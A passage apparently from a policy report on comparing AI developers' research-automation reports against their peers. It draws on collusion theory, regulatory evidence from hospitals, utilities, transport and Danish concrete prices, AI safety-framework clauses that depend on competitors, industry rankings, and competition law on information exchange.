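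The payoffs help explain why. A firm earned 400 per round from full collusion under either yardstick. Without collusion it would earn 353 under the all-firm average but only 144 under the others' average, so it had much more to lose if collusion ended. A firm that broke from the collusion also gained more under the others' average, earning 544 rather than 441, but not by enough to offset the larger loss. Firms therefore needed less patience to sustain collusion under the others' average, where the critical discount factor was 0.36, compared with 0.47 under the all-firm average. A regulator that reduces the profits firms can earn without colluding can give them a stronger reason to collude.

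Potters and colleagues found that players adjusted step by step, with no sign of the all-or-nothing punishment that the theory assumes. Under the others' average, a player whose cost had been lower than the partner's raised it in the next round 58% of the time and lowered it only 9% of the time. Potters and colleagues suggest that the others' average made players' intentions clearer. A player who raised their cost under it directly helped only the partner, who could take the move as an offer to cooperate. Under the all-firm average, the player also raised their own price cap, so their motive was ambiguous.

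The two experiments conflict less than they seem to. Potters and colleagues tested only two equal firms, and with that structure Dijkstra and colleagues also saw more collusion and higher prices under the others' average, although neither difference was significant. In their experiment, the others' average did better when firms were unequal or when there were three. AI developers are unequal and number more than two, which favours the others' average, but this is a weak basis for choosing a yardstick. Potters and colleagues expect the effects of the two averages to converge as the number of firms grows, because each firm's own cost becomes a smaller part of the all-firm average.

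### When the regulator sees only reports

Chong and Huet's model is closer to the problem of automation reports. In it, two firms have the same underlying productivity, which is either high or low and can change every period. Both firms know it, and the regulator asks each to report it. When productivity is high, both firms gain by reporting that it is low, because the regulator then allows them more generous terms.

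If the reports differ, the regulator concludes that productivity is high and that the firm reporting low productivity has lied. It can fine the liar, reward the honest firm, or both. Chong and Huet show that fines alone never break up the collusion, whatever the discount factor. When both firms lie, their reports match and neither is fined, so a firm that switches to honest reporting avoids no fine and gives up the gain from lying.

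A reward changes this. If lying together is worth *G* per round to each firm and the regulator pays *A* to a firm that exposes the other, the critical discount factor is

1 − *G*/*A*.

A reward of twice the gain from lying makes the threshold discount factor 1/2, and a reward of ten times the gain makes it 0.9. For a developer with a quarterly discount factor of 0.98, the reward would have to be worth more than 40 quarters of the benefit from lying. Chong and Huet doubt that a regulator could credibly promise very large sums. A generous reward could also tempt a low-productivity firm to claim high productivity, which limits what the regulator can safely offer.

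A regulator that audited any developer reporting well above its rivals would do even worse than one that relied on fines. If the others were understating, the regulator would audit the honest developer. A developer that stopped understating would therefore be penalized in the first round, in addition to losing the pattern of shared understatement later. And because developers differ, the regulator couldn't infer from the mismatch that anybody had lied.

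Reports can also be too low by the same amount without any coordination. Suppose a developer's true acceleration is *t*, it reports *r*, and the others' average report is *a*. Restrictions cost it an amount equal to *r*, the risk of exposure costs it (*r* − *t*)², and the regulator's pressure to match the others costs it *w*(*r* − *a*)². The developer minimises the total cost when

2(*r* − *t*) + 2*w*(*r* − *a*) + 1 = 0.

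If all developers have a true acceleration of 1.8x, they all send the same report, so *r* equals *a* and the pressure term is zero. Each reports 1.3x, however large *w* is. If their true accelerations differ, their reports still average 0.5x below the truth, because the gaps between each report and the others' average add up to zero. In this example, none of the developers is rewarding or punishing the others. They understate because they have the same incentive, and comparing their reports can't correct that. To improve the average report, the regulator would have to change the consequences of reporting a high figure or make it riskier to report a false one.

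### Paying a rival to keep quiet

A pattern that benefits the group may not be worthwhile for every member. If the others are able to pay a member who would otherwise leave, they can persuade it to stay. In the example of two unequal firms under the weighted average, the small firm gains nothing from collusion, while the large firm's manager earns 6 per unit instead of 4. Suppose that after every round in which both firms kept to the pattern, the large firm paid the small one 1 for each unit the small one sold. The critical discount factor would then fall from 1 to about 0.63.

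Tangerås (1999) studied collusion among firms whose private information is correlated, so that what one firm knows about its own productivity is partial evidence about another's. In his model, the firms write a secret contract about their reports before they learn their productivity, and they can't communicate afterwards. The published version, *Collusion-proof yardstick competition* (Tangerås, 2002), concluded that collusion harms society only if the firms can commit to side payments to one another for keeping to the deal.

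Tangerås also found that the benefit of yardstick competition disappears as the correlation approaches 1. A regulator can learn most about one firm from another's honest report when their figures are highly correlated, but in Tangerås's model collusion cancels this advantage. Laffont and Martimort (2000), in *Mechanism Design with Collusion and Correlation*, reached a much more hopeful result. In their model, the regulator approaches the ideal outcome as the correlation approaches 1, even though the firms can collude.

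Chong and Huet trace the disagreement mainly to whether the firms already have private information when they make their deal. If they do, they have reason to mislead each other as well as the regulator, and the regulator can exploit this. It can't if they make the deal before they have the information. Developers that settled into a lasting habit of understatement before any of them knew the next quarter's figures would be closer to the firms in Tangerås's model, and developers that made a deal after each had measured its acceleration to those in Laffont and Martimort's.

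AI developers have financial ties that could conceivably act as side payments. Google, for example, has invested in Anthropic and supplied it with computing power. If a developer owned 10% of a rival, and its candid report would bring restrictions costing the rival 30, the developer would bear 3 of that cost and have slightly less reason to report candidly. But the rival has no such incentive unless it also owns shares in the investor, and the size of the stake doesn't depend on what anyone reports.

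A cloud contract is more flexible, because a supplier can offer a discount or scarce chips when the contract comes up for renewal. However, Tangerås's firms can commit to their payments in advance, whereas a developer that promised a discount in return for a low automation report would be making an explicit agreement that no court would enforce. Without a promise, the customer would have to trust the supplier to reward it later. Dependence might have more influence than payment. A developer that rents most of its computing power from a rival could hesitate to publish a figure that drew regulators' attention to the rival, even if the two never discussed it.

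### What would make silent coordination easier?

Publishing reports lets every developer see at once when another has departed from the shared pattern. If a developer could report honestly for four quarters before its rivals noticed and responded, it would collect the gain from doing so four times. For the pattern to hold, δ⁴ rather than the quarterly discount factor δ would then have to reach the critical value. In the example with a critical value of 0.6, δ would need to be at least 0.88. Patient developers could still sustain the pattern despite the delay, but it would be more vulnerable to other pressures.

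To coordinate silently, developers also need to know which figure to report. Chong and Huet argue that identical firms needn't meet, because each can work out the collusive report for itself. They concede that in practice firms might have to coordinate how they keep their accounts. Developers aren't identical, but a round-number threshold gives them an obvious target. If restrictions begin at 2x, each developer can guess that its rivals would rather report a figure just below that. A regulator that saw four reports of 1.9x should be suspicious, although honest developers with similar true figures would also report similar numbers. It could learn more by checking whether the developers had recently changed their methods, and whether the changes had all moved their figures in the same direction.

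A common method may be the easiest thing to coordinate on, because no developer has to report anything false. In the earlier example, a staff survey gave 2.2x and a controlled trial 1.5x for the same true acceleration. If all the developers switched from surveys to such trials, their reports would fall by 0.7x, and each could defend the switch as an improvement in rigour. Each developer would need to choose only once, and its rivals could see the choice in its published method. Regulators need common definitions to compare reports, so they can't avoid this risk by telling every developer to measure in its own way. They would have to test the common method against other evidence before adopting it.

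### What would break the pattern?

Rivalry for investors works against joint understatement. In the example, each developer earned 10 per quarter from the pattern and nothing after it collapsed. If candid figures would bring each developer 12 per quarter from investors even after restrictions arrived, none of them would want to keep the pattern going. Anthropic, for example, made bolder statements about its 2x threshold to investors than in its system card. But rivalry for investors encourages higher figures whether or not they are accurate. If every developer exaggerated to impress investors, one that departed from this by reporting an honest, modest figure might have trouble raising money.

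Chong and Huet suggest that regulators make firms bid for the right to serve each area, because the prospect of taking over a rival's market can tempt a firm to break a collusive pattern. In their model, this works when the winner keeps the market for long enough and the firms are moderately patient. AI developers can already take one another's customers without such an auction, but a candid report would help a developer win customers only if they saw fast research as a sign of better products to come.

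Differences in speed could matter as much as differences in size. To report 1.3x, a developer with a true acceleration of 2.4x has to hide 1.1x, while one at 1.5x has to hide only 0.2x. The faster developer runs a greater risk of exposure. It also has more to lose from restrictions, so it may want the low reports to continue most, and it might have to offer the slower developer something to keep it from reporting honestly.

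Developers can also misread one another. In the Tilburg experiment, a player could tell from its price cap exactly what the other player had done. But a developer that sees a rival's report rise from 1.3x to 1.5x doesn't know whether the rival has become more honest or has sped up and is understating by as much as before. If it wrongly assumes the rival has become more honest and responds accordingly, it may end a pattern of understating that both wanted to keep. Frequent changes in true acceleration would make such mistakes more likely.

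Employees who move between developers know how their former employer arrived at its figures. Suppose there is a 10% chance each quarter that one of them exposes the understatement and ends it. In the example, this wouldn't be enough to make a developer report honestly, because it would still expect to profit from understating for several more quarters. If exposure also brought a penalty worth more than about seven quarters of the benefit, honest reporting would become the better choice. But employees who move can also help developers coordinate, by bringing their old employer's survey questions and telling their new colleagues how much it understates its figures.

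### Why a real slowdown is harder to sustain

A joint slowdown is harder to sustain than a joint understatement because developers can see each other's reports but not how much research each of them hands to AI. Suppose a slowdown is also worth 10 per quarter to each developer, but a developer that secretly speeds up gains 40 per quarter because it gets ahead with its next model. The discount factor over the time rivals take to notice must then be at least (40 − 10)/40, or 0.75. If they take four quarters, each developer's quarterly discount factor must be at least 0.93, compared with 0.6 for the understatement.

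A developer may also worry that a rival will use the slowdown to catch up or pull ahead permanently. Ending the slowdown later wouldn't restore the developer's position, so it would have little chance of retaliating. In the invented example, patient developers could still hold back, but only if they believed the lost ground was worth no more than the 40 per quarter.

Developers that want a real slowdown have an interest in accurate reports from everyone, because they would then learn sooner that a rival had sped up. Developers that only want to look slow have the opposite interest. If outside auditors could verify the reports, a developer that favoured a slowdown could invite them in and press its rivals to do the same, while one that was understating its figures would have a reason to keep them out.

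## What happened in industries where firms were judged against their peers?

Governments have compared hospitals, water companies, bus operators and railways with their peers for decades, so there is evidence from practice as well as from laboratories. Researchers can usually see what a firm spent before and after yardstick competition began, but not what it would have spent otherwise. They can attribute a difference in costs to the yardstick only if the reasons some firms faced it and others didn't were unrelated to the firms' efficiency, and few studies meet that condition.

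### Hospitals that recoded their patients

Medicare pays hospitals a flat rate for each stay, based on the patient's diagnosis group. A single hospital can barely influence the rates, but it can choose how to describe its patients. If Medicare paid, say, $6,000 for pneumonia and $9,000 for pneumonia with complications, a hospital that recorded a borderline complication would earn $3,000 more without changing the patient's treatment.

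Leemore Dafny (2005), in *How Do Hospitals Respond to Price Changes?*, measured this recoding using a 1988 rule change. Until then, many of the better-paid groups included patients who had complications or were over 69. Medicare then dropped the age criterion and recalculated its rates, which widened the gap between the better-paid and worse-paid groups, much more for some diagnoses than for others. Hospitals, especially for-profit ones, responded mainly by moving patients into the codes whose rates had risen most. Dafny found little evidence that hospitals admitted more of these patients or treated them more intensively. Because the rates changed for reasons unrelated to any one hospital's coding, this is a causal estimate of how prices affect coding. It does not show whether Medicare's yardstick made hospitals more efficient.

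An AI developer makes a similar choice when it decides whether Claude or another model "led" a task or only "collaborated" on it. The small number of developers makes the problem worse, because when one developer reclassifies tasks, it also changes the benchmark its rivals are judged against.

Officials can correct for recoding across a whole industry. When Medicare introduced a finer set of diagnosis groups in 2008, it cut every hospital's rates because it expected more generous coding. The cut also applied to hospitals that hadn't changed how they coded. A regulator that added 0.3x to every developer's acceleration figure to allow for understatement would likewise penalise the honest developers, who would soon start to understate too.

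### Water companies that can't merge freely

When the government sold the ten regional water authorities in England and Wales in 1989, 29 smaller private companies were also supplying water. Mergers have since reduced the total by more than half. Each merger leaves Ofwat with one fewer company to compare, so water companies face a special merger regime on top of the ordinary rules, under which the CMA must consider whether a merger would harm Ofwat's ability to make comparisons. In 1996, the government blocked bids by Wessex Water and Severn Trent for South West Water after the competition authority at the time objected on these grounds.

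The effect of the comparisons themselves is difficult to measure. Ofwat applied them to every company, so there was no similar group without them, and privatisation changed ownership and investment at about the same time. A fall in costs after 1989 would therefore not by itself show that the comparisons caused it.

No special regime protects the number of AI developers, but a merger that removed an average comparator would deprive a regulator of little information. Under the earlier assumptions about honest reports, going from five developers to four raises the unexplained share of the variance from 25% to 26% if developers' figures have a correlation of 0.8, and from 81% to 83% if the correlation is 0.3. The loss could be much greater for a particular developer, for example if it was the only one with a carefully audited report.

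A regulator can also lose comparators in ways that a merger regime wouldn't cover. A developer may stop publishing, or several may adopt the same measurement software and start making the same errors.

### Norwegian buses and the choice of contract

Norway's counties took over responsibility for local bus subsidies in 1986. Some bargained with each company separately, while others adopted a standard cost model, which *Contract Efficiency in Public Transport Services* (Gagnepain and Ivaldi, 2019) describes as a yardstick. The model calculated an expected cost per kilometre for drivers, fuel and maintenance on each type of route. It determined the subsidy for every company in an area, so a company that spent less than the standard gained. Twelve of the 19 counties introduced contracts based on this kind of model between 1986 and 1995, according to Johansen's *Contractual Form and Performance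 in the Norwegian Bus Industry 1986-96*.

In an early version of *Yardsticks on the road*, Dalen and Gómez-Lobo (2001) analysed 1,136 annual observations of bus companies over 11 years and found that yardstick contracts significantly reduced operating costs. Because they followed companies over time, they could allow for local conditions that stayed the same, such as the shape of the network. Gagnepain and Ivaldi report that in the 2003 version, companies with yardstick contracts showed less than half the cost inefficiency of the others. For example, if a company with a traditional contract spent 12% more than necessary, a comparable company with a yardstick contract would have spent less than 6% more than necessary.

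Johansen found a smaller difference. Companies with standard-cost contracts spent nearly 4% less per vehicle-kilometre, after he allowed for things like speed, passenger numbers and city traffic.

These are associations, because the counties chose their contracts. Gagnepain and Ivaldi explain that if efficient companies tend to get the demanding contracts, those contracts will look effective even if they change nothing. Dalen and Gómez-Lobo acknowledged that the choice of contract complicated their result. Johansen's data give some idea of how large the distortion could be. Some counties signed "efficiency agreements" that required companies to cut costs by a set amount each year or face competitive tendering, and these companies had costs nearly 3% higher than the rest. Johansen suggests that counties may have used the agreements where costs were already too high.

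A working paper, *Regulatory contracts and cost efficiency in the Norwegian Bus Industry* (2002), covered the same number of observations and years but accounted for how counties had come to choose their contracts. With that accounted for, the type of contract no longer seemed to affect efficiency. One possible explanation in the paper is that bus companies had enough bargaining power to weaken the yardsticks in practice, but it leaves the question open.

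Costs per kilometre fell by 17.5% across the bus industry between 1986 and 1996. They fell faster from 1992, after a new law allowed counties to put routes out to tender. Only 2% to 3% of services were tendered, but Johansen thinks the threat of tendering may have been enough to make companies more careful with money. If so, the companies were responding partly to the prospect of losing their routes, and an AI developer with a poor automation report faces no similar threat.

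The Norwegian evidence suggests that a scheme for AI developers would be hard to evaluate. Researchers with more than a thousand observations reached opposite conclusions, and five developers reporting quarterly for two years would produce only 40. If the scheme were voluntary, the developers with the best evidence would probably join first, and the scheme would seem to have improved their reports even if it had not.

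### Japanese railways and a formula that aged

Mizutani and Usami (2016), in *Yardstick regulation and the operators' productivity of railway industry in Japan*, recount that Japan's transport ministry began comparing railways in the 1970s, long before it had an official yardstick. The ministry calculated a productivity index for each large private railway and sometimes allowed a smaller fare increase than the railway had requested. It kept the calculation secret, even from the railways, so they could not know how to improve their scores.

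In 1997, the ministry introduced a public formula for 15 large private railways, 6 companies from the former national railway and 10 subways. For the private railways, the ministry runs separate regressions for the costs of maintaining track, power lines and vehicles, and of operating trains and stations. Each regression uses all 15 railways, including the one under review, and two or three characteristics such as traffic density. The regressions produce a standard cost for each railway. If a railway spends more than the standard, the ministry counts only the standard towards its fares. If it spends less, the ministry counts its actual cost plus half the difference.

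If the standard is 100, a railway that spends 110 can recover only 100 through fares, while one that spends 90 can recover 95. The ministry adds up the results for all five types of cost, so a poor result in one can cancel good results in the others. In 2000, the Keihan railway earned bonuses in four types, but its result in the fifth, the cost of running its trains, cancelled them entirely.

Estimates of the effect vary. Mizutani, Kozumi and Matsushima (2009) found in *Does Yardstick Regulation Really Work?* that railways under the new system improved their cost efficiency by about 11.5% between 1995 and 2000. Mizutani and Usami point out that the yardstick's estimated effect was statistically significant only at the 10% level, weaker than the usual 5%, and may have been marginal.

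Mizutani and Usami compared five large railways around Osaka, Kyoto and Kobe with five small ones that stayed under the traditional rules. Using data for 1990 to 2011, they measured productivity, the amount of service a railway provides for the labour, equipment and other inputs it uses. Overall productivity followed almost the same path in both groups, falling until 2001 and then rising, and the small railways improved more in maintaining track and running trains. Mizutani and Usami found no clear evidence that the yardstick had helped. Their comparison is better than a simple before-and-after one, but it still shows only an association. The small railways were not a random sample, and with only ten companies, one unusual case could affect the result.

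The railways also show that improving a service can lower its measured productivity. The average load on the large railways during the busiest hour of the morning fell from 168% of capacity in 1990 to 125% in 2011. Passengers had more room, but each train carried fewer of them, so measured productivity fell. Similarly, a developer that assigned more people to check AI's work could look less efficient even if the extra checking was worthwhile.

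The formula itself became less reliable over time. Mizutani (2014) found in *Yardstick Regulation in Japan's Railway Industry* that 15 years after the formula was introduced, some of its estimated relationships were no longer statistically significant or had the wrong sign, as if, for example, heavier traffic reduced track wear. A formula for AI research could become unreliable within a single reporting year, because railways change slowly while Anthropic's automation index jumped within six months.

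### French water companies and the missing rivalry

France has no national water regulator and no national yardstick for water prices. Local authorities run the service themselves or hire a private operator. The industry is relevant because the same few companies face each other repeatedly, as AI developers would in a reporting scheme. Chong and Huet's collusion model offers no evidence that French water companies colluded. The two economists examined actual prices in a separate study with a third.

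For that study, *Auctions, Ex Post Competition and Prices*, Chong, Huet and Saussier (2005) collected prices from 1,637 local authorities in 2001. Three companies held more than 90% of the private market. The economists measured competition in each region with the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squares of the operators' market shares. The index is 1 for a monopoly and one third for three companies with equal shares.

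Prices were lower where private operators faced more competition from publicly run services, especially when a contract was close to expiring, but not where more private operators were present. Chong and colleagues interpret this as companies behaving better when they fear losing the contract. Operators rarely lost contracts, though. Of those up for renewal in 2001, only 11% went to a different company. The price findings are associations, and the lack of an effect from private rivals doesn't prove that they colluded.

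In July 2002, France's competition authority, the Conseil de la concurrence, found that the two largest water groups held about 85% of the market and had abused their joint dominance, according to its own summary, *Water market* (2004). The groups had set up joint subsidiaries in several regions, and on several occasions the parent companies didn't bid against them. The authority imposed no fines, partly because merger officials hadn't objected to the subsidiaries and local governments had often asked for them. It asked the economy minister to consider breaking up the subsidiaries.

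In 2010 the European Commission raided the offices of Veolia, Suez and Saur in a price-fixing inquiry. It opened a formal investigation in January 2012 but closed it about a year later for lack of evidence, according to CPI, a competition news service. The only penalty was a fine on Suez, reportedly for breaking a seal on an office door during the raids.

The French cases suggest that open business ties can weaken rivalry even without secret meetings, so a regulator should know which AI developers share ventures or supply one another. They also suggest that companies may respond more to an alternative outside their group than to one another. In French water, that alternative was a town running its own supply. For automation reports, it might be an outside evaluator's estimate, such as METR's figure for Anthropic.

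### Safety rules that depend on a competitor

Some AI companies already judge themselves against their peers in their safety frameworks, which set out the precautions they will take as their models become more dangerous. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a London non-profit, examined how they do this. Thirteen organisations had published frameworks by October 2025, and at least six of them referred, explicitly or implicitly, to how much risk their models add beyond what competitors' models already pose.

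| Company | How the framework used other models, as of October 2025 | Introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | It might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent measures | October 2024 |
| OpenAI | It could adjust its safeguards if another developer released a similarly dangerous model without comparable ones | April 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | It might adjust security if its model was not meaningfully different from public models with weaker security | February 2025, reworded in September |
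| Meta | It treated a model as critical only if a catastrophic scenario would not happen without that particular model | February 2025 |
| Microsoft | It considered what a model added to available tools, including models that anyone can download | February 2025 |
| Amazon | It considered what a model added to public research and existing tools | February 2025 |

Only Anthropic and OpenAI justified the approach in any detail. If a terrorist can already get help from a rival's unprotected model, refusing that help prevents little harm. Strict safeguards also take time and money, which may put a careful company at a disadvantage. OpenAI required itself to confirm the rival's position rigorously, judge that overall risk would not rise meaningfully, announce the change, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. Anthropic said it would acknowledge the overall risk and press the American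 government to regulate.

Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can make these judgements reliably. A company would have to know how capable a rival's model is and how well its safeguards work, including any that outsiders can't see. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it was still unsure whether its own model had crossed a threshold.

Even with good information, the argument often fails. It assumes that criminals know which model has the weakest safeguards, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using two models together. It doesn't work for accidents at all. If a model sometimes gives dangerous medical advice, a second company that relaxes its safeguards will expose more people to such advice, and more will be harmed. Loss of control risks also add up. If two models each have an independent 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one escapes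 is nearly 2%.

The brief also describes how standards could fall. One careless company could prompt the rest to weaken their safeguards quickly, or many small relaxations could add up without anyone noticing. Suppose five companies each block 95% of dangerous requests, and then one drops to 80%. If the others only have to stay slightly above the weakest company, they can drop to 81%, and then to 71% if the weakest later falls to 70%. The share of dangerous requests that gets through at these four companies would then have risen from 5% to 29% without any of them breaking the rule.

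Here the worst performer sets the standard, which is the reverse of a best-practice yardstick. Using the others' average would slow the decline but might not stop it. In the example, the four companies could at first drop only to about 91%. That would lower the average and let them drop to about 88% in the next round, and they would keep moving towards 80% as long as the fifth company stayed there. The clauses also let a company relax when a rival is careless, but none of the passages that Williams and colleagues quote requires a company to do more when a rival improves.

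Williams and colleagues consider it sensible to ask how much risk a model adds to a baseline, and they cite a principle in European transport regulation that a new system must be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. But they find it hard to imagine a regulator letting an airline relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

Williams and colleagues analysed what companies' policies permitted in October 2025, and the wording has kept changing. By then, Google DeepMind had already removed a broader statement that its adoption of safety measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Anthropic has replaced the May 2025 version of its policy, which they quoted, with the one in force since July 2026. The table therefore records how such clauses have worked, and a company's current policy may differ.

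Automation reports could make such clauses easier to use. A developer that required people to approve all AI-written changes to its training code might read that a rival had automated 90% of the same work with only spot checks. The report would provide evidence of weaker safeguards, which is now hard to get. Even an accurate report might lead the first developer to supervise its own research less.

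### Do rankings change what companies do?

Outside groups have publicly ranked AI developers since 2023. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by Stanford University researchers, scores developers out of 100 on how much they disclose about their models. The average score was 37 in October 2023, 58 in May 2024 and about 40 in December 2025.

The averages aren't directly comparable from year to year. In 2023, the researchers scored ten developers on public information they could find. In 2024, they asked developers to submit reports and scored the fourteen that did. Each developer disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators, so much of the improvement came from the request for reports. In 2025, the researchers changed many of the indicators and added companies such as DeepSeek and xAI, so some of the fall may reflect a harder test and different companies.

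The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, publishes the AI Safety Index, in which a panel of experts grades companies from A to F. Six companies appeared in all of the first three editions, and their grades were as follows.

| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | D+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C− | C |
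| xAI | D− | D | D |
| Meta | F | D | D |
| Zhipu AI | D | F | D |

Five of the six companies finished with a better grade than they started with, but the institute changed its indicators and its panel between editions. Companies also had reasons to improve besides the ranking. California and the European Union were introducing rules on frontier AI in 2025, and Meta published its first safety framework that February. A rise in Meta's grade could reflect the ranking, the prospect of regulation, or a promise it had already made.

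The clearest evidence that ranking changed conduct is the new information that developers gave the Stanford researchers in 2024. They supplied it for the index, so it's hard to explain without the index. It concerns disclosure, though, and neither index has shown that ranking made a company's research or products safer. The organisers of an index could test its influence by choosing some practices at random and scoring them in secret for a year. If companies improved more on the published practices than on the secret ones, the difference would be a causal estimate of the effect of publication.

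## Who should see the reports, and what does competition law allow?

A public ranking can lead developers to disclose more, as the Stanford index did, but rivals read it too. A developer that knows its rivals' figures can move its own closer to them. A regulator that compares automation reports must therefore decide who may read them. Competition law also limits what developers may tell one another.

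### Three ways to disclose a report

A regulator could publish every report under the developer's name, keep the reports confidential, or publish only averages and totals for the industry.

| Arrangement | What the public learns | What rivals learn |
|---|---|---|
| Public reports by name | Each developer's figures and methods | The same, including which developer has changed its figures |
| Confidential reports to a government body | Only what the government's decisions reveal | Nothing from the reports, but something from how the regulator treats them |
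| Published industry aggregates | The industry's average and its trend | The average of the other developers, once they subtract their own figure |

Public reports get the most scrutiny, because an employee who knows a figure is false can object to it, and so can an investor who heard a different one. If developers report in confidence, only some officials and a few staff see the figure. But public reports also show every developer which rival has departed from a shared pattern of understatement, and this helps to keep the pattern going.

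Rivals can't copy from confidential reports, and developers can include details in them that they would leave out of public ones. However, a regulator that uses yardstick competition has to act on the comparison, and doing so reveals information about the others. If officials tell a developer at 2.4x that it is 0.8x above the others' average, it can work out that the average is 1.6x. Officials could say less, as Japan's transport ministry did when it kept its productivity index for railways secret. But then a developer wouldn't know how to improve, and one that faced restrictions would probably go to court to see the reasons.

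Confidentiality also covers only the report itself. A developer may still publish its figures or give them to investors, and Anthropic has done both.

### Why an average hides little

Publishing only aggregates does little to keep individual reports confidential when there are few developers. If *n* developers report and the regulator publishes the mean, *m*, a developer that reported *r* can work out that the other reports add up to *nm* − *r*.

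If only two developers report, each can work out the other's figure from the published mean. A developer that reported 2.4x and sees a mean of 1.9x knows that its rival reported 1.4x.

With three developers, each can use the mean to work out the sum of the other two's figures. Suppose they report 1.5x, 1.8x and 2.4x, so the mean is again 1.9x. The developer at 1.5x knows that its rivals' figures add up to 4.2x, but not how they divide. If the fastest developer has published its own 2.4x, though, the slowest can work out that the third reported 1.8x, even if that figure was confidential. Part-ownership could have the same effect. Microsoft, which also trains its own models, owns roughly 27% of OpenAI, according to aicentral's newsletter article *The “Safety” Cartel*. If that stake gave Microsoft access to OpenAI's figure, Microsoft could subtract it from the sum in the same way.

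If the regulator publishes the average of all five reports, each developer can work out the average of its rivals' reports, which is the yardstick the regulator judges it against, though nobody can calculate an individual rival's figure from the mean alone. In the earlier example, the five developers honestly reported 1.5x, 1.6x, 1.7x, 1.6x and 2.4x, which gives a mean of 1.76x. The fastest can multiply this by five, subtract its own 2.4x and divide by four to get its yardstick of 1.6x. It then knows what to report next time if it wants to blend in, and so does every other developer that does the same calculation.

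Changes in membership reveal more. If the published mean for four developers was 1.6x last quarter and rises to 1.76x when a fifth joins, anyone can calculate that the newcomer reported 2.4x, provided the other four figures haven't changed.

An average makes it harder to single out a developer that stops understating. If all five report 1.3x and one switches to 1.8x, the mean rises to 1.4x. The others can't tell from the mean which developer switched, or whether every developer had a small real increase instead. The regulator could hide the switch by rounding the mean to the nearest 0.5x, since both 1.3x and 1.4x round to 1.5x. But rounding would also hide a real increase from 1.3x to 1.7x from the public.

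### When Denmark published concrete prices

A Danish attempt to help customers shows how publication can go wrong. In October 1993, Denmark's Competition Council decided to publish the prices individual firms actually charged for ready-mixed concrete. Firms posted list prices but gave each customer a confidential discount, typically a quarter of the price or more. The Council hoped that builders would shop around once they could see these discounts.

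Denmark's competition authority collected invoices from 18 concrete production sites in three regions. For each site, it published the list price, the average price and the average of the five lowest prices for two grades of concrete, usually about three months after the sales. *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?* (Albaek, Møllgaard and Overgaard, 1997) reports that average prices for the two grades rose by 19% between January and October 1994, while consumer prices rose by 1.9%.

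The change was clearest around the city of Aarhus. The first figures came out on 8 April, and between April and July prices at four nearby sites rose by 20% to 25%. Early in the period, prices had differed from the local mean by up to 30%, but by the end they were within about 2% to 4% of it, and the largest discounts had disappeared.

A secret discount wins customers before rivals can respond. Once rivals can see the discount, they can match it, so a firm has less to gain from offering one.

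Albaek and colleagues checked for other causes. Construction was recovering from a recession, and concrete production rose by almost 20% in 1994 but was still below its 1991 level. A capacity shortage was also unlikely, because firms used only about 41% of their capacity in 1987, when they made over 50% more concrete than in 1994. Wages and energy prices barely moved in 1994, and cement became cheaper.

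The regional differences also fit the idea that publication weakened competition. Prices rose much less in Copenhagen, where the Council had sampled only half the sites, and in northern Jutland, where the sites were too far apart to compete much. The evidence is circumstantial, because Albaek and colleagues had no prices from before 1994 or from regions where the Council published nothing. But the Council reached a similar view and stopped publishing in December 1996. It acknowledged that list prices and actual prices had converged only because actual prices had risen.

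The Danish figures were useful to the firms partly because they were reliable. The industry's trade association told Albaek and colleagues that its members didn't report their sales prices to it. The economists suggest that a firm with a reason to give secret discounts would also have a reason to misreport them, so a survey by the association might not have been credible. The Council solved this problem by using real invoices. Auditing automation reports would also make them more credible to both rivals and the regulator. It would make it harder for developers to understate their figures together, so those that wanted to coordinate would have to coordinate on how much research they actually gave to AI.

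Automation reports are less precise than prices for concrete, and a developer doesn't win customers simply by reporting a different number. But the Danish case is a reason not to assume that a three-month delay prevents coordination.

### The safety zone that disappeared

American competition authorities once gave companies a numerical guide to safe exchanges of information. In 1996, the Department of Justice (DOJ) and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) issued policy statements on health care that covered surveys of hospitals' prices and wages. The agencies would not normally challenge a survey if it met these conditions:

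- a third party managed it;
- the data were more than three months old;
- at least five providers contributed to each statistic, and none accounted for more than 25% of it;
- readers couldn't identify any provider's figures from the results.

Companies in other industries used the zone as a guide too. The Danish scheme would have failed its conditions because it named every site.

Five AI developers would just meet the minimum, so the statistic would fall outside the zone if one stopped reporting. In a simple average, each would account for 20%. But if the average were weighted by computing power and one developer had 35% of the total, its share would exceed the 25% limit. Even if an average met every condition, each developer could use it to calculate its own yardstick, the average of its rivals' figures, because the zone protected only individual figures.

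The agencies withdrew the health-care statements in 2023. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), they later withdrew their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which also contained safety zones. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ, FTC Must Update Antitrust Guidelines to Uphold Sherman Act* (2026) dates that withdrawal to December 2024. The agencies opened an inquiry into new guidance in February 2026 and took comments until late May, but aicentral reported afterwards that they had issued no replacement.

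The withdrawals removed an assurance that a cautious company lawyer would want before approving a shared survey. They didn't change the underlying law, and an exchange outside a safety zone was never automatically illegal.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, wants the agencies to restore the 1996 zone as a first step. Its *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026) also propose judging exchanges by whether the information is strategic or routine, current or historical, and company-specific or aggregated. By that test, a two-year-old industry average for AI-written code is fairly harmless to share, but a developer's current split of computing power among its projects is not. Chan and colleagues similarly rate data on computing use as highly sensitive and staff surveys on productivity as having low sensitivity.

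*Comments for the Record*, from the think tank American Action Forum, suggests a new safety zone with a minimum number of firms, a maximum market share for each, or both. Frontier AI has so few developers that strict limits might rule out any useful average.

### When do similar reports become an agreement?

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, applies to contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. American courts don't treat parallel conduct alone as an agreement, so five developers can each report 1.9x because each guesses that the others will without having made one. They would be making an agreement if their executives settled on 1.9x in a phone call.

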